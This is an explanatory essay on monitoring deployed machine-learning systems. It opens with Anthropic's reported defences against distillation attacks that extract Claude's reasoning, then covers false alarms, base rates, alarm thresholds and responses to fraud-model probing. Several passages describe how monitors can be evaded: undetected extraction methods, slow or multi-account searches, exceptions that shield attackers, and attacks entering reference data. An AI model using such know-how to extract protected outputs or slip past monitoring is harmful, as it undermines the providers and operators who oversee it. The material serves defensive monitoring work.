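In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new measures had cut the amount of data copiers harvested by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that the reduction is measured in reasoning tokens extracted. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times*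 (2026) notes that the figure comes from Anthropic's own estimates of extraction on its platform. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around all the new measures, and that it doesn't know how long the reduction will last.

The reduction reflects the combined effect of several measures, so it isn't a detection rate. Anthropic restricted how clients can reuse Claude's reasoning, added classifiers that block attempts to extract it, and imposed stricter usage limits on accounts that keep trying. It also closed tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign's start.

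It could also overstate the fall in copying, because Anthropic can only estimate the extraction it detects. Suppose copiers take 100 units of reasoning and Anthropic detects 80. If the detected amount falls to 4 and the other 20 units don't change, the measured reduction is 95%, but the true reduction is 76%. The gap widens if some copiers also switch to methods that Anthropic doesn't detect.

Copiers can still learn from what remains available. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, gives results from Anthropic's own tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. A student model trained on Claude's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%. Without the student's score before training, we can't tell how much the summaries helped, but using them instead of the full reasoning lowered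 its score by 8.6 percentage points.

The same article reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from copiers. Such revenue gives providers a reason not to look hard for copiers, which partly offsets the suspicion that providers exaggerate the problem.

Anthropic's classifiers also block some honest users' requests. The company puts their false-positive rate below 0.1%. If this is a fraction of requests, a developer whose software sends 5,000 a day could have up to five wrongly blocked each day on average. The errors probably affect mostly developers whose work resembles copying. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, so a customer may pay for one that was wrongly blocked.

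Other restrictions affect honest developers even when no classifier makes a mistake. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that the company's API now returns an error if a client changes the earlier part of a conversation and sends it back with Claude's reasoning. Some legitimate software does this to shorten long conversations or change the tools available to the model. Developers can have the reasoning removed instead, but this can make the model produce many more tokens. Anthropic first applied the rule to new accounts, where it saw the most abuse, and later to all accounts on its newest models.

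The 0.1% rate doesn't cover these errors or the closed accounts. The number of closures that Anthropic reversed on appeal would give a rough minimum for how many honest customers it mistook for copiers.

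## How operators set alarm levels: surveys, interviews and base rates

The false-alarm rates so far come mostly from theory, experiments and companies' own announcements. To learn whether anyone acts on alerts, researchers have had to ask the staff who receive them, and some engineers say they ignore most alerts.

### What operators report

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 engineers responsible for deployed machine learning models. Many had put alerts on every feature and prediction. One said people were "getting bombed with these alerts". Another estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and could recall only one critical alert in years.

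A third engineer said that "no one knows how to set those predicate values", meaning the alarm levels, and that this was harder than building the alert software. When the person who chose the levels left a company, their successors had trouble interpreting the values. At another company, new engineers panicked during their first two turns on call, so the team had them shadow a colleague until they knew the usual patterns. Experienced engineers preferred to read and filter the alerts themselves rather than silence them, since even a false alarm can inform someone who knows what is normal.

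One company was building a second model to hide the kinds of alert that engineers usually ignored. In the first version of *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an engineer there gives the example of an alert that had appeared about 1,000 times and that staff had ignored 45% of the time. Hiding such alerts could reduce the workload, but tired staff also ignore real problems, and the model would learn to hide those too. Training it on what investigations found would be safer.

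The 90% figure is one person's estimate, and 18 interviews can't establish how common the problem is. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) used focus groups and acknowledges that its researchers recorded what engineers said about their monitoring but didn't compare it with their alert settings or incident tickets.

Surveys reach more people than interviews. For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, most of them contacted through LinkedIn, and 77% said they monitored their live systems. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) estimates that companies monitor only 39% of live models. Both figures could be right, because the first survey counts someone who monitors one model out of five as monitoring.

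About three quarters of the people who monitored had encountered problems in live systems, compared with about half of those who didn't monitor. Monitoring may have revealed the problems, or people may have started monitoring because of them. Only 34% of the participants, or about 31 people, answered the question about difficulties. They complained of false alarms, extra work and trouble configuring alarm levels.

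The US National Institute of Standards and Technology heard similar complaints. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It lists baselines and alarm levels among the gaps in current practice. One participant didn't know what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly. The report doesn't give the number of participants who raised each problem.

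Researchers and vendors have offered many monitoring tools but tested few of them in use. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, and 78 of them present a monitoring method or product. Of those 78, 45 give no formal evaluation and only nine report a test in live production. Preventing alert fatigue is rarely a stated aim. In an earlier review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), it makes up 0.4% of the goals listed and appears in only one source.

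### Why most alerts are wrong

Computer security teams have had this problem for longer. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected four years of network alerts from one security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's network for attacks. The alerts numbered 115 million, about 79,000 a day.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained why even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Attacks are so rare that a small false-positive rate, applied to a huge number of normal events, gives more alerts than the attacks do. If a fraction π of clients are probing, and the monitor flags a fraction d of them and a fraction f of the others, then

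alert precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Suppose the payment company has 100,000 clients a day and 10 of them are probing. With 95% detection and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor flags 9.5 probers and 100 honest clients on average, so its precision is about 9%. Perfect detection would hardly help, because 10 correct alerts and 100 false ones still give a precision of only 9%. To reach one half, the company has to reduce the false-positive rate to about 0.01%. The table shows the precision for other cases, all with 95% detection:

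| Clients probing, out of 100,000 | False-positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 9% | 49% |
| 100 | 9% | 49% | 90% |

Precision therefore changes with the amount of probing even if the monitor works as before. But the number of alerts is a poor guide to the amount of probing. If the number of probers doubles from 10 to 20, the daily number of alerts rises only from about 110 to 119, an increase of less than one standard deviation.

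Human review removes many false alarms, but not all. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports that 12 employees of a security operations centre correctly judged 83% of the real alarms they were shown from their own workplace, though they rarely gave a correct reason. If the payment company's analysts were right 83% of the time about both probers and honest clients, they would correctly identify about 8 of the 9.5 probers but also mistake 17 of the 100 honest clients for probers. About two thirds of the clients they identified as probers would be honest.

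Checking false alarms can require an impractical number of staff. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) estimates 442,000 false alerts an hour, based on typical false-alarm rates and data volumes from 2011. If each analyst checked about 12 alerts an hour, every shift would need more than 37,000 analysts.

### Setting the alarm level by replay

An operator can avoid this by deciding how many alerts its staff can check, then finding the alarm level that produces that number. Suppose the payment company's analysts can examine 20 clients a day. The company runs last month's traffic through the monitor without acting on the results, and records the statistic for each client on each day. With 100,000 clients and 30 days, it has 3 million values. Twenty alerts a day would make 600 in the month, so it sets the alarm level at the 600th highest value. It should then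 check the level on a different month, because the level was chosen to produce 600 alerts on the first one.

Replaying last month's traffic at a proposed alarm level has an advantage over using a formula, because real traffic includes retries, unusual shops and busy weekends. Replay lets operators control how many alarms they have to review, but not the false-positive rate, because last month's traffic probably contained some probing. Operators also can't tell from it how many probers the new level would miss.

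The company should also check which clients trigger the 600 alerts. If most come from the same 25 shops, the analysts would spend every morning on clients they had already cleared. Suppressing repeat alerts for a month after a check would leave time for other clients, although a shop could start probing during that month.

Operators can also do without a fixed alarm level. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, suggest ranking security alerts by risk and having analysts work down the list until they run out of time. An alert ranks higher if it is severe, if its type is rare or doesn't recur at regular intervals, or if many alerts or many kinds of alert affect the same machine or user at about the same time. Across eight datasets, the ranking's average AUC for telling real alerts from false ones was 0.92, compared with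 0.72 for ranking by severity alone.

An AUC doesn't directly measure how many real alerts analysts will find near the top of the list. If the risk scores of real and false alerts are both normally distributed with the same spread, analysts who review only the alerts that score above 99% of false ones would find about 37% of the real ones at an AUC of 0.92, and about 7% at 0.72. The higher AUC is a big improvement, but it still leaves most real alerts unread. The datasets came from one company network and four test environments, so the gain elsewhere is uncertain. Uetz and colleagues also cite security teams that reported fewer false alarms after adopting similar methods, including one where the share of correct alerts apparently rose from 7% to 33%.

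Ranking suits a team with fixed working hours. On a quiet day, though, analysts check 20 harmless clients, and in a large attack the 21st client, which they don't check, may be as suspicious as the first. It therefore makes sense to also keep a high alarm level above which the company calls in extra staff.

### Choosing reference data

Reference data should come from the same season and the same kind of customer as the traffic being tested. Suppose the company blocks 0.5% of payments on an average Saturday, and that this share varies between Saturdays with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. For a million independent payments, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.007 points. An alarm set three of those smaller standard deviations above the average would go off on about a third of normal Saturdays. The company should instead base the alarm level on the variation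 between past Saturdays. Even a rough estimate of that variation takes at least a couple of months of data. For Christmas, the company may have only one or two useful examples.

Setting separate alarm levels for customer segments can remove many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 clients are travel shops with naturally high scores. On a given day, 5% of them exceed the general alarm level, compared with 0.01% of other clients. The travel shops cause 50 of the roughly 60 false alarms that day. If the company gives them their own level, which only 0.1% of them exceed each day, the total falls to about 11.

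The drawback is that a prober with a travel shop's account can now behave more strangely before anyone notices. Alarm levels for small segments are also unreliable because they rest on few extreme values. A month of data on 1,000 travel shops contains only about 30 values in the top 0.1%, and a month on 50 shops would contain one or two.

The company should require a change to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter. On a day with a million payments, a rise in the blocked share from 0.50% to 0.52% has a p-value of about 0.5% under the binomial formula, but is only 200 more blocked payments. In a segment with 1,000 payments, seven blocks instead of the expected five is a 40% rise, but chance alone would produce at least seven about 24% of the time. A monitor that requires both a significant result and a rise of at least a quarter would ignore both cases. The minimum rise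 should depend on how many extra blocked payments would lead somebody to act.

### Testing many features or clients

Tests on many features need a correction, such as Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the k-th with k times the Bonferroni limit. It then flags the feature with the largest p-value that is within its limit, along with every feature ranked before it.

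Here is an invented example with ten features and a significance level of 5%:

| Rank | Feature | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amount | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Country | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Merchant type | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Hour of day | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Device | 0.150 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 to 10 | Five others | above 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

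Bonferroni flags the amount and the country. Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first four, including merchant type, even though that feature's p-value is slightly above its own limit.

Bonferroni limits the chance of flagging any unchanged feature to 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the average share of flagged features that are false alarms to 5%, provided the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. If no feature has changed, both raise an alert on at most 5% of days, but when something has changed, Benjamini–Hochberg gives the investigator a fuller list. Neither corrects for repeating the tests every day, so the company still needs a stricter level or a sequential monitor.

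The same procedure can set an alarm level for clients. If the company accepts that half of its alerts will be false on average, it can run Benjamini–Hochberg at a level of 50% on all 100,000 clients. With 10 obvious probers, it will flag about 20 clients, and the effective false-positive rate is 20 × 0.5 / 100,000, or 0.01%. The base-rate calculation gave the same rate for a precision of one half, but it required the company to know how many clients were probing. The procedure doesn't, and it becomes stricter on a day with only one prober.

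However, the p-values must be accurate far into the tail, so the company can't use a binomial formula that treats all clients alike. It can instead compute each client's p-value by ranking the client's value among the 3 million replayed values, preferably among those from the same segment.

### Confirming alerts and measuring misses

A second test can remove many false alarms if it uses different evidence. Suppose the monitor flags 9.5 probers and 100 honest clients, and a second test also flags 90% of those probers but only 5% of those honest clients. About 8.6 probers and 5 honest clients remain, so precision rises from 9% to 63%.

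This calculation assumes the two tests make independent errors. If the second test just repeats the first on the next day's payments, a shop with naturally high scores will probably fail both. If half of the 100 honest clients are shops like this, 52.5 honest clients remain flagged and precision is 14%. A better second test would check whether the client's queries are converging on one amount, much as the two-stage detector of Lee and colleagues looks for a trend among similar queries.

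The best way to confirm a distribution shift is usually to check the model against a sample of labeled cases. Suppose the model is normally wrong about 5% of the time and the company wants at most about a 1% chance of a false confirmation. With 100 labels, it has to find at least 11 errors to confirm a shift. If the error rate has doubled to 10%, it will find that many only 42% of the time. With 300 labels, it has to find at least 25 errors, and it will detect a doubling about 85% of the time. A small sample with few errors therefore doesn't prove that a shift is harmless.

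All these steps reduce false alarms, but each can also hide real changes. Naveed and colleagues recommend in their review that operators test monitors on past incidents or injected faults before relying on them. The payment company could copy real clients' traffic, insert a ten-query search for the decision threshold into each copy, and count how many copies the monitor flags. If it flags 170 out of 200, the detection rate is 85%, give or take 5 percentage points. The company can test for faults the same way, by converting one merchant's amounts to cents in the copied traffic.

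The company should repeat these tests whenever it changes an alarm level, a minimum size or a confirmation step. A result of 85% applies only to searches like the ones the company inserted, so a slower search, or one spread over several accounts, needs its own test.

### False alarms, delay and costly misses

A monitor can usually avoid false alarms by waiting for more data. Suppose the company processes a million payments a day and normally blocks 0.5% of them, and it wants to detect a rise to 0.6%. It tests the blocked share in consecutive batches. The table gives the batch size at which the monitor has about an even chance of detecting the rise in the first full batch, assuming independent payments and no daily pattern:

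| Alarm level, in standard deviations above normal | Payments per batch | Time to fill a batch | Average time between false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20,000 | 29 minutes | less than a day |
| 3 | 45,000 | 65 minutes | about a month |
| 4 | 80,000 | 115 minutes | several years |

Waiting an extra half hour or so reduces false alarms from more than one a day to about one a month. The delay is worthwhile if a person has to respond. In the survey by Naveed and colleagues, about 40% of participants said that finding and fixing a problem took three days or more, so another half hour would make little difference to them. But a script can test thousands of stolen cards in an hour, so the delay matters a lot in that case and the company needs a fast automatic response.

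The right number of false alarms also depends on what a miss costs. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) makes the general point that a missed attack and an unnecessary investigation have different costs. If checking a client costs €10 and stopping a prober saves €500, an alert is worth checking whenever it has more than a 2% chance of being right, and a monitor with 9% precision is well above that threshold.

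Before lowering the alarm level, though, the company should look only at the additional alerts. Suppose a lower level would raise detection from 95% to 99% and the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. Each day, the company would catch 0.4 more probers and check 900 more honest clients, spending about €9,000 to save €200. If each missed prober cost €50,000, the same change would save €20,000 and be worthwhile. Similarly, several false sepsis alerts for each true one may be acceptable in a hospital because a missed case can be fatal.

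The calculation assumes that staff check the thousandth alert as carefully as the first, which is doubtful given the interviews. If overloaded analysts read only a tenth of the alerts, chosen more or less at random, a monitor that flags 95% of 10 probers leads them to about one. A stricter monitor that flags only half of the probers would lead them to five if they read every alert. When misses are very harmful, a company that lowers its alarm level therefore also needs more analysts or a better second test.

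### Refreshing the reference data

Reference data become outdated as customers and products change, but recent traffic may include an attack. A simple precaution is to leave a gap between the reference data and the traffic being checked, such as the 30 days that Kore and colleagues used for X-rays. This gives the company time to find and remove an attack before it enters the reference data, but doesn't help if the attack goes unnoticed for months.

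Monthly refreshes can also hide a gradual change. Suppose the near-threshold share rises by 5% of its value each month and the company raises an alert only at a rise of 25%. No month-to-month comparison would trigger the alert, even though the share would be 28% above its starting value after five months. The company should keep an old reference set that it never updates, and compare each new set with it before use. It can also limit how many payments any one client contributes, so that a single busy script doesn't dominate the reference set.

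Before each refresh, the company should remove only confirmed attacks and faults, because removing everything the monitor flagged makes false alarms more common. Suppose the monitor flags the most extreme 0.1% of client-days, all of them honest. If the company removes them and again sets the level at the top 0.1% of what remains, the new level is where the top 0.2% used to begin, and false alarms double.

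Staff also make exceptions for particular clients or situations that keep causing false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist in sets of attack-detection rules. The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed had a similar problem with filters on their models' outputs, and one considered old filters too risky to remove even after the model had improved. An exception for a travel shop would also protect a thief who takes over the shop's account, so the exception should have a named owner and an expiry date.

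After each refresh of the reference data, the company can rerun its injected searches and past incidents through the monitor. If the monitor misses one it used to detect, the new reference data may contain something similar.

### Matching the response to the evidence

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma that follows from the low base rate. Acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding. An operator can also respond to weak evidence in ways that do little harm if the alert is wrong:

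| Evidence about a client | Plausible precision | Response | Effect on an honest client |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One statistic above a low alarm level | about 10% | log it and run a second test | none |
| Two different kinds of evidence agree | about half | limit the client's queries and ask an analyst to review | some payments are late |
| An analyst finds clear proof, or labels confirm fraud | above 90% | block the client, with a way to appeal | loses the service |

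Limiting how often a client can query the model is particularly useful against probing. A client allowed one query an hour needs ten hours for a ten-query search, which gives an analyst time to investigate. But the same limit could block most of a busy shop's sales, so it should apply only to payments that score close to the decision threshold.

Blocking is worthwhile if the expected saving exceeds the expected harm. If a prober costs the company €500 and losing an honest client costs it €200, it should block when the probability of probing is above 200/700, or 29%. If the honest client is a large merchant worth €5,000, the threshold rises to 91%. Automatic blocking at a precision of 9% would fall below both thresholds and cut off about 100 honest clients a day.

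For a distribution shift, there may be no client to block. The mildest response is to log the alert and wait for the next batch. A stronger response is to collect labels. If the labels show the model has become worse, the company can send more decisions to people or switch to an older or simpler model. Several engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study kept such a model ready. The company should decide in advance who may make the switch, because otherwise the person on call at night may have to choose between leaving a failing model running and turning it off without permission.
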